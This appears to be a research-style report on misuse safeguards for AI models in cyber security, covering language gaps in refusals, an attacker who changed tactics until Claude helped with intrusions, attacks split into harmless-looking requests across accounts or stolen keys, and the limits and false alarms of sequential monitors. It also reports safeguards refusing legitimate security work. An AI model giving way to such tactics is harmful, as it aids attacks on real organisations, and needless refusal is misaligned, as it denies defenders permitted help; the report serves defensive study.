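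The attacker seems to have written in Spanish throughout, so Spanish alone cannot explain why Claude started to comply. The claim of authorisation alone cannot explain it either, because according to Bloomberg the attacker had already made that claim when Claude objected. Claude complied only after the attacker changed tactics, so the new tactics are a better explanation than the language.

The objections also show that Claude recognised the danger. When the attacker asked it to hide traces of the activity, Claude replied that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". (A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw.) This was a fairly subtle judgement, because so much security work can serve both defence and attack. Bloomberg quotes the reply in English and doesn't give the original language, but the prompt was presumably in Spanish. If so, Claude's later compliance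 was not due to a general inability to recognise harmful cyber requests in Spanish.

The attacker may also have chosen Spanish simply for convenience. Dragos found that the attacker had OpenAI's models write up their analysis in Spanish, and someone who wants to read results in Spanish probably finds it easiest to write in Spanish too.

Spanish may still have made a difference. Claude might have objected more often in English, or held out for longer than 40 minutes, and one campaign in one language is not enough to tell. But there is little reason to expect a large effect, because Spanish is a high-resource language and most of the large gaps researchers have measured are in languages with far less text. For the same reason, the Mexican case does not show how Claude would have responded in a low-resource language.

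Language may matter less to safeguards that check what an agent does. Claude executed nearly five commands for every prompt, and those commands would have looked much the same if the attacker had written in English. Developers would still have to test this, because the model judges in the institutes' agent exercise were less accurate in some languages even though they could see the agents' actions.

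### Anthropic's cases from 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Mexican intrusions fall within that period but are not among the case studies. Six of the groups in the cyber section differed widely in language, resources and motive.

| Group | Language | Who was behind it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian (one operator) | Spies whose methods and targets fit a Russian state group | More than 20 organisations targeted |
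| GTG-10007 | Chinese | A spying operation whose members included two university students | About 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | French (one operator) | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Thousands of organisations lost data through one supplier |
| GTG-50020 | Russian | Criminals seeking money | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50021 | Russian and Ukrainian | Criminals selling fake access to Claude | No total given |
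| GTG-50029 | French | One politically motivated individual | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Anthropic says the attackers in these cases gained speed, scale and depth because models took over work from people. It does not say that using another language helped any of them evade a safeguard. Its report gives no refusal rates by language, so readers cannot tell from it whether Claude was more willing to help in Russian than in English.

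All of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Stronger safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers also had fewer opportunities to use Mythos because Anthropic initially restricted it, and some misuse may have gone undetected. The finding also doesn't show that the safeguards work equally well in every language.

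Newer reports from OpenAI add little on this point. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, one targeting operation and covert influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers an October report about propaganda, including a Russian campaign in Latin America. Propagandists have to write in their audience's language, so their choice of language doesn't suggest that they were trying to evade a safeguard.

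### What attackers gain from multilingual models

Attackers benefit from models' command of many languages. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that sells tools for stealing email accounts and committing fraud with them. The service uses an OpenAI model to translate stolen emails for customers who don't read English, which makes the emails easier for them to use.

In a larger example from outside cybersecurity, Anthropic's September report describes a French advertising company that used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible attention, so the company gained more in output than in influence.

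In both cases the operators benefited from the model's language skills and did not need its safeguards to be weaker in any language. Better refusal training in low-resource languages would therefore not remove this advantage. Translation requests are also common and usually harmless, and an email often contains nothing to indicate whether the requester stole it.

### Evidence that would show a language effect

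AI companies could look for a language effect in their own records by comparing how often a model refuses cyber requests in each language. But this comparison could mislead them, because people who write in different languages may ask for different things. Suppose a model refuses 60% of openly harmful cyber requests and 10% of dual-use ones in each of two languages. If openly harmful requests make up a larger share of the total in one language, that language will have a higher overall refusal rate, even though the model refuses each kind of request equally often in both.

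| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are openly harmful | 50% | 20% |
| Share of requests that are dual-use | 50% | 80% |
| Overall refusal rate | 35% | 20% |

The overall rates differ by 15 percentage points, although the model treats each kind of request identically in both languages. To avoid mistaking such a difference for an effect of language, a company would have to compare the same version of the model's answers to requests that ask for the same thing, with the same context and the same claims about authorisation.

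If an attacker was refused, repeated the request in another language and got help, that would suggest, but not show, that switching languages helped, because models sometimes answer a request they refused a moment earlier. If a model complies with a request 20% of the time at random, an attacker who tries five times in the same language has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The company would need to repeat the request many times in both languages to find out whether the switch mattered.

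A company would also need about 290 independent requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 80% to 70%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One attacker's 1,088 prompts would not be independent, because they belong to the same project and often build on each other. In a language that few attackers use, a company might need years to collect enough cases.

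Records of detected misuse are also biased if a monitor misses more misuse in some languages than in others. Fewer cases in those languages will reach investigators, and the company may conclude that attackers rarely use them. Outsiders can also discover misuse, as Gambit did in the Mexican case through material the attacker had left publicly accessible. Anthropic's own systems detected GTG-1002, but the Mexican case is only one case and differed from GTG-1002 in many ways besides language, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's monitoring works worse in Spanish.

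Companies can avoid much of this bias by running the comparison themselves. They could take harmful requests from cases they have already investigated, have native speakers translate them, and submit each version to the model many times with all the usual safeguards on. They could include languages in which they have never detected an attack. They would need to publish refusal rates in each language for both the harmful requests and similar legitimate ones, but they would not need to publish the requests.

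## Can a monitor that sees the whole sequence recognise a harmful purpose?

A monitor that checks one request at a time is unlikely to catch a harmful project split into ordinary-looking parts, so researchers have built monitors that read the requests together. In tests, the better ones catch more than nine in ten harmful sequences, but they often raise so many false alarms that they would overwhelm reviewers on a real service, where nearly all users are harmless. Most of the tests also compare harmful sequences with everyday tasks rather than with legitimate security work, which is much harder to distinguish from an attack.

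### How much one request can show

Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and malicious users are twice as likely as legitimate ones to send a certain kind of dual-use request. Before a user sends anything, the odds that they are malicious are 1 to 9,999. One such request doubles those odds, which raises the probability to about 0.02%. A classifier that blocked every request of this kind would block about 5,000 legitimate users for each malicious one.

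A better classifier would not help, because the example already assumes one that uses all the information in the request's wording. A single request would show that its sender is probably malicious only if malicious users were about 10,000 times as likely as other users to send it. Some openly harmful requests may meet that standard, but an ordinary part of a larger project does not.

Evidence from several requests multiplies. If a user sends *n* requests of this kind, and each one is independent evidence, the probability that the user is malicious is

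*P* = 2<sup>*n*</sup> / (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 9,999)

| Linked requests | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

Independence is a strong assumption. Someone repairing a software flaw may ask one question and then nine that follow from it, and those nine add little evidence about the person's purpose. If ten requests provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the probability falls from 9% to 0.08%.

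The gain also depends on linking the requests to one another. If the monitor receives the 14 requests as two unrelated sets of seven, each set gives a probability of only 1.3%. GTG-1002's use of many accounts would have weakened the evidence in this way.

### The first monitoring studies

In the 2025 workshop paper *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could work out the purpose behind a series of requests. They used 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation, and divided harmful tasks into parts that seemed harmless. GPT-4o, now an old model, refused about 50% of the harmful tasks when whole and 10% when split. Models acting as monitors then judged whether the purpose was malicious or benign, and were right up to 86% of the time.

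That is the best result on a small set of tasks, and accuracy is a poor guide to how well a monitor would work on a real service. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a monitor that never flags anyone is 99.99% accurate.

Chen and colleagues found that the monitors were much less accurate on the parts than on the harmful instruction as a whole, and that unrelated harmless tasks in the sequence made them far worse. Neither basic changes to the prompt, nor combining several monitors, nor using a more capable model reliably helped. The researchers called for monitors with specialised training.

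The trouble that unrelated tasks cause is a flaw in the monitors, because the evidence of a harmful purpose is still in the sequence. In the example above, a request that malicious and legitimate users are equally likely to send does not change the odds that the user is malicious, so a good monitor would ignore it.

Members of the same group were much more optimistic in their next paper, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (ICLR 2026). They built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks covering general agent work, image generation and question answering. Their monitor, a small model with a carefully written prompt, judges the whole sequence of requests each time the user sends a new one.

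The best version reached a defence success rate of 93%. It beat both Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It remained effective when the researchers added many random tasks and tried to defeat it with automated methods. They concluded that guarding against split-up tasks is "surprisingly easy".

The 93% success rate depends partly on how DecomposedHarm scores monitors. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) explain in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that it credits a monitor for any flag at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. That is the last request in 479 of the dataset's 582 harmful agent tasks, so a monitor can get full credit for flagging the first one, when there may be nothing suspicious to see. The success rate also does not measure how many harmless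 sequences the monitor flags. And because the dataset mixes several kinds of task, 93% is not an estimate for cyber misuse.

### A stricter test of the same idea

Pramod and colleagues retested the ICLR paper's prompts with a limit on false alarms. For the 582 harmful agent tasks and 583 harmless ones, Google's Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools, which gave the monitors a full record of an agent at work. The researchers also made a second version of each harmful record with harmless requests mixed in. Each monitor scored the record from 1 to 10 as it grew, and the researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of the harmless records.

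With Gemma 4 as the monitor, five of the ICLR paper's nine prompts caught 93% to 95% of the harmful records, close to the original result. The other four exceeded the limit at every threshold because they gave 10% to 31% of the harmless records the highest possible score. With a second model, two of the nine prompts failed in this way.

A 10% limit is generous. Pramod and colleagues used it because most of the monitors could meet it. They also looked at a 2% limit for Gemma 4, using three main monitors on two kinds of attack. In five of those six combinations, no threshold met the 2% limit.

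The retest also shows how much it helps to read the whole conversation. These results are for four monitors that used Gemma 4, with at most 10% false alarms.

| What the monitor judged | Harmful records flagged | First flag came while the harm was under way |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in the light of the conversation | 94% | 43% |
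| Suspicious quotations that a first step had picked out | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation worked better than reading one message at a time on all nine models for which Pramod and colleagues tried both. But the single-message monitor still did surprisingly well. If every step had looked innocent, it should have flagged harmful records about as often as harmless ones, which is no more than 10% of the time.

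The likely reason is that many of the steps were harmful in themselves. In 636 of 1,059 harmful records, the agent took at least one such step before it reached the final goal. Some of this comes from how the records were made, because Gemma 4 was shown the goal and sometimes acted on it too soon. Real projects may also contain harmful steps, but these results probably overstate how well a monitor would do against a project whose steps are all acceptable on their own.

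### When a flag comes too early

A flag counts in the table's last column only if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the goal. In one record of 72 messages, this period runs from message 25 to message 68. The best monitor placed its first flag within this period in only half of the harmful records. The true figures are probably lower, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same harmless records on which they measured false alarms. Choosing them on separate records lowered the figures for Gemma 4 by about 12 percentage points on average.

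Almost all the badly timed flags were early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparatory steps. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the error was in the label, which came too late. The remaining flag had no good reason.

An early flag is useful if it leads to closer monitoring. It may be a mistake if it cuts the user off, because the decision then rests on preparation alone, which in cyber security is often dual-use.

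Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful records in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the purpose of the conversation still flagged 82% to 99% of these versions on nine of the ten models tested. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48%. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm.

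That is reasonable for a monitor meant to stop an agent, but less so for one meant to find malicious users. A user may well respond to a refusal by trying another way, as the Russian-speaking operator in OpenAI's case did.

Judging the whole conversation can also work poorly when the malicious text comes from someone other than the user, as with instructions hidden in an email that an agent reads. Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors could tell agents that obeyed such instructions from agents that ignored them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Gemma 4 monitor that judged the conversation's purpose scored 0.52, while the one that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985. A company that treated the first monitor's flags as evidence against users would accuse people who were themselves the victims of an attack.

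All of these records are synthetic, and models also labelled the message where the harm began. A second model labelled 40 of the records and chose the same message as the first in 27. The timing results are therefore less certain than the results on whether a monitor flagged a record at all.

### Memory across separate conversations

A harmful project may run over many conversations, and a monitor would normally read each one alone. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested "stateful" defences, which remember each user's earlier requests. Their project is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

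The project found that splitting a task helps people get answers that a model would refuse to give directly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which introduces the DecompBench benchmark, found that agents are also more vulnerable to harmful tasks when the tasks are split up. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can misuse a combination of models even if each model is safe by itself.

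Brown and colleagues propose a defence that first scores every request on its own. It keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are, and a model then reads those together and classifies the user as malicious or not. The researchers tested it on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests.

Memory helped one model much more than the other. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.71 on single requests and 0.86 with the memory, where 0.5 is chance. A much smaller safety classifier, which the researchers trained on examples of split-up tasks, went from 0.76 to 0.79. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better use of context. The workshop study found no such automatic benefit from more capable models, so a developer would have to test each monitor.

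Harmless requests were a problem here too. A simpler defence that kept only the most recent requests lost the suspicious ones once enough others followed. Keeping the most suspicious requests avoids this, but the false alarm rate still rose considerably when a large share of the requests were harmless.

The scores are lower than in the retest by Pramod and colleagues, where the best monitors reached about 0.96. One reason may be that Brown and colleagues' harmless requests had much more in common with the harmful ones. To represent legitimate users, they used questions that leading models nearly always answer, drawn from a dataset about hazardous subjects, while the retest used ordinary tasks with several steps. Their approach is closer to cyber security, where so many requests are dual-use, but their tests of misuse used 50 biology questions and no cyber ones.

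The defence also relies on the company being able to trace a user's requests to one person. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this requirement in *TwinGate*, which links requests by meaning alone, with no information about who sent them. They trained one model to place the parts of a harmful project close together, even when the parts concern different subjects. A second model, which they left untrained, checks that the requests really are similar, so that people who merely share an interest are not mistaken for a group of attackers.

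Sun and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated stream of requests from many users, which included harmful projects that were not in its training data. The monitor detected more than 76% of these projects, with a false alarm rate below 0.2%. That rate is far lower than in the other studies, but the harmless requests came mainly from general collections of instructions. Requests from security professionals would probably cause more false alarms.

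A later theoretical paper suggests that linking requests by meaning has limits. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that a service cannot provide robust protection while wrongly blocking few requests unless it has further evidence or control, such as a reliable way to link identities.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a service has a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor flags 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of all sessions correctly.

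| Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The first row is close to the best results in the retest. For half of its alarms to be correct, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful sessions could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 11,000. The retest could not have measured a rate that low, because it counted false alarms on 525 harmless records, and one mistake among those is a rate of about 0.2%. To be reasonably confident of meeting that standard, a developer would need to test the monitor on about 33,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

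The result also depends on what share of sessions are malicious. If 1,000 of the million sessions were malicious, the monitor in the second row would raise 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so 8% of its alarms would be true. The companies' misuse reports do not show which case is closer to reality.

A monitor with a low false alarm rate per request can still flag many legitimate users. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless requests, independently of one another, a legitimate user who sends 30 requests has about a 6% chance of being flagged at least once. Someone who uses the model all day for work will almost certainly be flagged before long.

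A flag from such a monitor therefore justifies a second look but not a ban. This supports staged review, in which a cheap monitor checks everything, a more expensive one rechecks what the first flagged, and people review only what is still flagged. The low cost and short delay of the ICLR paper's monitor matter most at the first stage, which handles all the traffic.

If the second monitor also catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it would flag 81 malicious and 100 harmless sessions out of the 10,089 that the first monitor flagged. At ten minutes a session, reviewers would need about 30 hours to check these, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for everything the first monitor flagged. But the two monitors together would miss 19 of the 100 malicious sessions, compared with ten for the first monitor alone.

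This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. The first monitor has already flagged every harmless session that reaches the second, and if developers built the second on a similar model, it will probably flag many of them too. If it wrongly flagged half of them, reviewers would get about 5,000 false alarms along with the 81 real cases. The second monitor is most useful when it has information that the first did not, such as the account's earlier sessions.

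### Sequences in other languages

None of these monitoring studies appears to have compared languages. The closest test is in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which used multi-message jailbreak conversations. The researchers machine-translated the conversations and scored the models' answers, so the results do not show how well a monitor would have done. The models gave harmful answers much more often in these conversations than in response to single requests. The rate varied by language, and in at least two languages it was lower than in English.

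Poor understanding of a language could harm a monitor of sequences more than a check on single requests, because the errors compound. In the example at the start of this section, each request doubled the odds that the user was malicious. Suppose the monitor misses some of the meaning in another language, so each request multiplies the odds by only 1.5. After 14 requests, the probability is about 3% instead of 62%, and the monitor needs 24 requests to reach 62%.

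The errors could also add up against legitimate users. The institutes' exercises showed that model judges can be too lenient in one language and too strict in another. If a monitor slightly overestimates the risk of each harmless request in some language, people who write in that language will look more suspicious the longer they use the model.

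## What protects against misuse beyond refusal, and what does it cost legitimate users?

Anthropic and OpenAI now use several safeguards beyond refusal with their most capable models. Some of these address harmful projects that are split into smaller tasks, but the companies' published results do not show how many such projects the safeguards stop, or how well they work in languages other than English. The drawbacks for legitimate users are easier to see, and many of them affect security professionals.

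| Safeguard | Does it address the language gap? | Does it address the splitting gap? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Only if they work well in the language | Only within the text they receive | High overall detection rates |
| Detectors that read a model's activations | Possibly | Little on their own | Tests of the whole system |
| Account monitoring | Indirectly | Yes | Individual cases, no detection rate |
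| Bans and shared indicators | Little | Yes, if someone links the accounts | Individual cases |
| Access for verified professionals | Partly | Partly | Completion rates for defenders' tasks |

### Classifiers and activation detectors

Anthropic trains the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to sort cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use requests are part of ordinary security testing but involve imitating an attack. Low-risk dual-use requests are more useful for defence than attack, and benign requests offer little chance of abuse. Anthropic intends to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. It also blocks a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, because its "safety margin" stops any request that does not look very clearly safe.

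The safeguards work in two stages, according to SC Media. The first screens the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and the second uses a classifier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for higher-risk uses. If the model's activations suggest that it is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Another system covers every conversation. A fast classifier picks out messages on sensitive topics such as cyber security, and a slower model then assesses whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules.

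Detectors that read a model's activations could catch harmful requests that refusal training misses in some languages, if commercial models resemble the small open-weight models that researchers tested. In those models, the activations often still contained information about harm in languages where the model failed to refuse. But the signal was weakest in low-resource languages and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the cases that would matter most for security work.

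A two-stage system also depends on its first stage working in every language. Suppose the fast classifier sends the slower model 98% of harmful messages in English and 80% in another language, and the slower model catches 95% of those it receives in either language. The system would catch 93% of harmful messages in English and 76% in the other language, with the gap coming entirely from the classifier.

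In a poorly covered language, a wide safety margin will block more legitimate users if the classifier is merely uncertain, and will not help if the classifier confidently mistakes harmful requests for harmless ones.

The public evidence shows that these systems recognise fairly open cyber requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and later Fable 5.1 did only about as well in cyber tests as the older model that takes over when the classifiers fire. OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks in Astra, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. It does not break down these results by language.

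OpenAI says it trains biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Developers could do the same for cyber misuse, but both would still need training examples in other languages.

### Monitoring and banning accounts

In its account of the threats to Astra, OpenAI describes how a user can combine individually allowed steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful project. It therefore assesses the risk of whole campaigns as well as single answers.

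When an account passes a risk threshold, it may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, limit what it can do, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI has also trained a stricter version of Astra's refusals, which rules out most of the dual-use help the model would normally give, and applies it to accounts it considers higher risk. It also gives its monitors more context on those accounts.

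This measure is well suited to split-up tasks because the account's history changes how the model treats the next request. It may also help in languages other than English, since a flagged account faces stricter refusals whatever language it uses next. But the monitors have to flag the account first, and if they miss misuse in some language, an attacker who writes only in that language may never be flagged.

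OpenAI has not said what share of split-up cyber projects this approach catches. Its closest published test covers self-harm and violence, using conversations in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also runs the test with safety signals from the user's other conversations. Astra did better on it than earlier models. A cyber version would measure how often split-up projects get past safeguards much more directly than a jailbreak test does.

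Some requests are difficult to link to one another. OpenAI's separate monitor for misbehavior by the model itself cannot connect certain requests from other companies' software because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. A misuse monitor would have the same problem unless it could link the requests another way.

After banning an attacker, a company can warn others. Anthropic published indicators of compromise with several of the cases in its September 2026 report; critics had complained that its account of GTG-1002 lacked them. It also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Sharing can help when attackers split a project between companies, because information about an account banned at one company may help another understand puzzling requests. Indicators such as network addresses also work regardless of the language an attacker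 writes in, but someone has to detect the attacker before there is anything to share.

### Access for verified professionals

A company can also try to verify who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting its focus from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted, as well as on the model. It also announces that OpenAI is expanding verified access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

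OpenAI has since divided this access into two tiers, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and adjusts the safeguards around general-purpose models. Daybreak Red gives approved users models specially trained for advanced security research and testing.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for the first, which covers defensive work. The second is for organisations whose staff carry out authorised attacks to test security, and it allows up to 75 users. The third covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application for that tier with the US government. Some uses are off limits in every tier, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

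Verifying users offers a way around the disagreement between Campbell et al. and Linder et al. over whether safeguards can judge intent. A business registration or a record of published security research is harder to fake than a typed claim of authorisation, and it means the same thing whatever language the user writes in. Verification does less to close the language gap for unverified users, who still depend on the ordinary safeguards.

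Verifying users also only partly addresses the problem of attacks split across several requests. A verified user's requests are easier to trace to a person or organisation, which helps investigators and may discourage misuse. But verified users are also allowed to make more of the requests that could form part of an attack, so OpenAI and Anthropic keep monitoring them. Neither company gives a rate of misuse within its programme, so outsiders cannot tell how well the checks screen out attackers.

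### Stolen keys

Account monitoring and verification both assume that the person using an account is its owner. Anthropic describes several attackers in 2026 who used API keys stolen from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's own. These keys are secret codes that let a customer's software use Claude. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, and another ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

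An attacker can resell a stolen key or use the model at the owner's expense. The attacker's activity also appears to be the owner's. This makes split-up tasks even harder to detect, because the attacker's requests are mixed with the owner's ordinary ones, and harmless requests made several of the monitors in the previous section less accurate. An attacker with keys from several customers can also divide the project among their accounts, so that each account shows only part of it.

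Closing the account may cut off a victim along with the attacker. If the customer attaches a user identifier to each request, the developer can act against one user instead of the whole account, but this does not help if the attacker uses the customer's key outside the customer's product.

Theft of verified accounts is a particular danger because their safeguards are weaker. Anthropic says that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened security in response to such risks. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which are physical devices for logging in. Anthropic requires organisations in its first tier to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys in that tier from December 15.

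A seven-day limit would have interrupted the three-week case at least twice, unless the attacker had also stolen the replacement keys. But the limit applies only to the verification programme, so ordinary customers can still leave a key unchanged for much longer.

### Models that anyone can run

These account measures don't work on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. The developer cannot see the requests, ban the user or update a copy the user has already downloaded. Refusal training is the main safeguard that comes with the model, and the user can modify the model. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model but cannot make anyone run it. Companies that host open-weight models for customers can still monitor their own services.

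The largest measured language gaps are in small open-weight models, so refusal, the safeguard that remains, is weakest there. The developer has to fix this gap before release, either with more safety training or by recalibrating refusals. No equivalent fix exists for tasks split across requests, because only the user has the whole sequence.

How strict a commercial service should be also depends on what other widely available models can do. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that those models cannot find. If many models can already find a flaw, Anthropic thinks letting defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it does more good than harm. This reasoning is sound as long as Anthropic can tell the two kinds of flaw apart, which gets harder as other models improve.

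### What security professionals lose

The best public evidence of how much these protections hinder legitimate users comes from OpenAI's system card, which compares the share of tasks the same models completed with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a software flaw can be exploited | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
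| Simulated attacks to test security | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The differences come from the safeguards, since the models' underlying abilities were the same. Defenders need to do the first kind of task to decide which flaws to fix first, but unverified defenders can get almost no help with it from Astra.

OpenAI chose tasks on which it expected verified access to matter, and an unverified attacker would ask for some of the same things, so these figures don't measure how often the models wrongly refuse requests in everyday use. Both models reached 100% with Daybreak Blue on finding, analysing and patching flaws.

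Even verified users get refusals. In a separate test of advanced requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while a specialised model in the Red tier completed 95.0%. Its predecessor had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. Anthropic also warns members of its programme that its safeguards may still block work that their tier allows.

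Companies' definitions of a false positive can understate how often safeguards block legitimate users. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive when the classifier was not supposed to block the request. By that definition, Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although its classifiers still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic deliberately blocks high-risk dual-use requests on Fable 5, including those from authorised testers. The definition excludes these blocks, even though they are false refusals for the testers. Companies should report both classifier errors and deliberate blocks that affect legitimate users.

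The defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied is still a better guide to the burden on working defenders, because the requests came from people doing the job. But safeguards have changed a great deal since the models in that study came out, so repeating it on current models, with and without verification, would fill an important gap.

Applying for access can also delay or exclude legitimate users. Anthropic aims to decide on first-tier applications within two days and second-tier ones within two weeks, but high demand has slowed the second tier. Defenders who apply only after an attack has started may have to respond without it. Only organisations can join the upper tiers. A small testing firm without one of the listed accreditations needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Skilled people who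 work alone, or in countries where these certifications are rare, may find it harder to qualify.

OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt long-running agents or work that does not seem directly related to cyber security.

Companies can reduce some of the burden on legitimate users by improving their classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after an update, biology questions sent users to a weaker model about 85% less often in the company's tests. This suggests that a company can remove a large share of unnecessary blocks within months of a model's release, although the result comes from biology rather than cybersecurity and does not show how many harmful requests the new classifiers catch.

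### The cost of extra caution in another language

*ROK-FORTRESS* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. This let Lee and colleagues check whether models that refused more often in Korean were better at recognising harm or simply refused more of everything.

| Version of the prompt | Closed models: harmful refused | Closed models: harmless refused | Open-weight models: harmful refused | Open-weight models: harmless refused |
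|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original setting | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean, original setting | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

The fairest comparisons are between the first two rows and between the last two, because only the first two include prompts that mention no particular country. When only the language changed, closed models refused about 4.5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and about 4 points more of the harmless ones. In relative terms, refusals rose by about 7% for harmful prompts and by a third to three-fifths for harmless ones.

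Raising the block rates for harmful and harmless requests by similar percentage points can be a poor trade-off, because legitimate users are far more numerous. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests on such subjects, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the rates in the first two rows, moving from English to Korean would block 47 more harmful requests and about 4,260 more harmless ones.

The answers that models did give were also less harmful in Korean. Few of the prompts concern cyber attacks, and the harmless ones deliberately resemble harmful ones, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. Still, if a developer closed a language gap only by making a model more cautious, that language's speakers would have more of their harmless requests refused.

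### Privacy

A monitor can detect a project that runs over several conversations only if the company keeps some record of them. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, except for the internal work of organisations already exempt from retention for its most capable models. OpenAI says it may limit arrangements under which it keeps no data for customers with access to its more permissive models. It mentions in particular customers on other companies' platforms, because it may know less about who they are and what they are doing.

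Retaining records of security work is unusually risky because they may describe unrepaired flaws or the layout of a client's network, which a thief could use to plan attacks. People who apply to Anthropic as individuals also have to provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

A company could keep less user data. For example, the memory defence that Brown and colleagues tested stores only a user's 30 most suspicious requests. That is better for most people's privacy, but a security tester's most suspicious requests are also likely to be the most sensitive. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the amount Anthropic holds.

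### How developers should test for both gaps

Developers should first test safeguards with matched requests that differ only in language. Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart on the same subject, so that developers can tell better judgement from general caution. For cyber safeguards, the counterparts should come from real security work rather than everyday questions.

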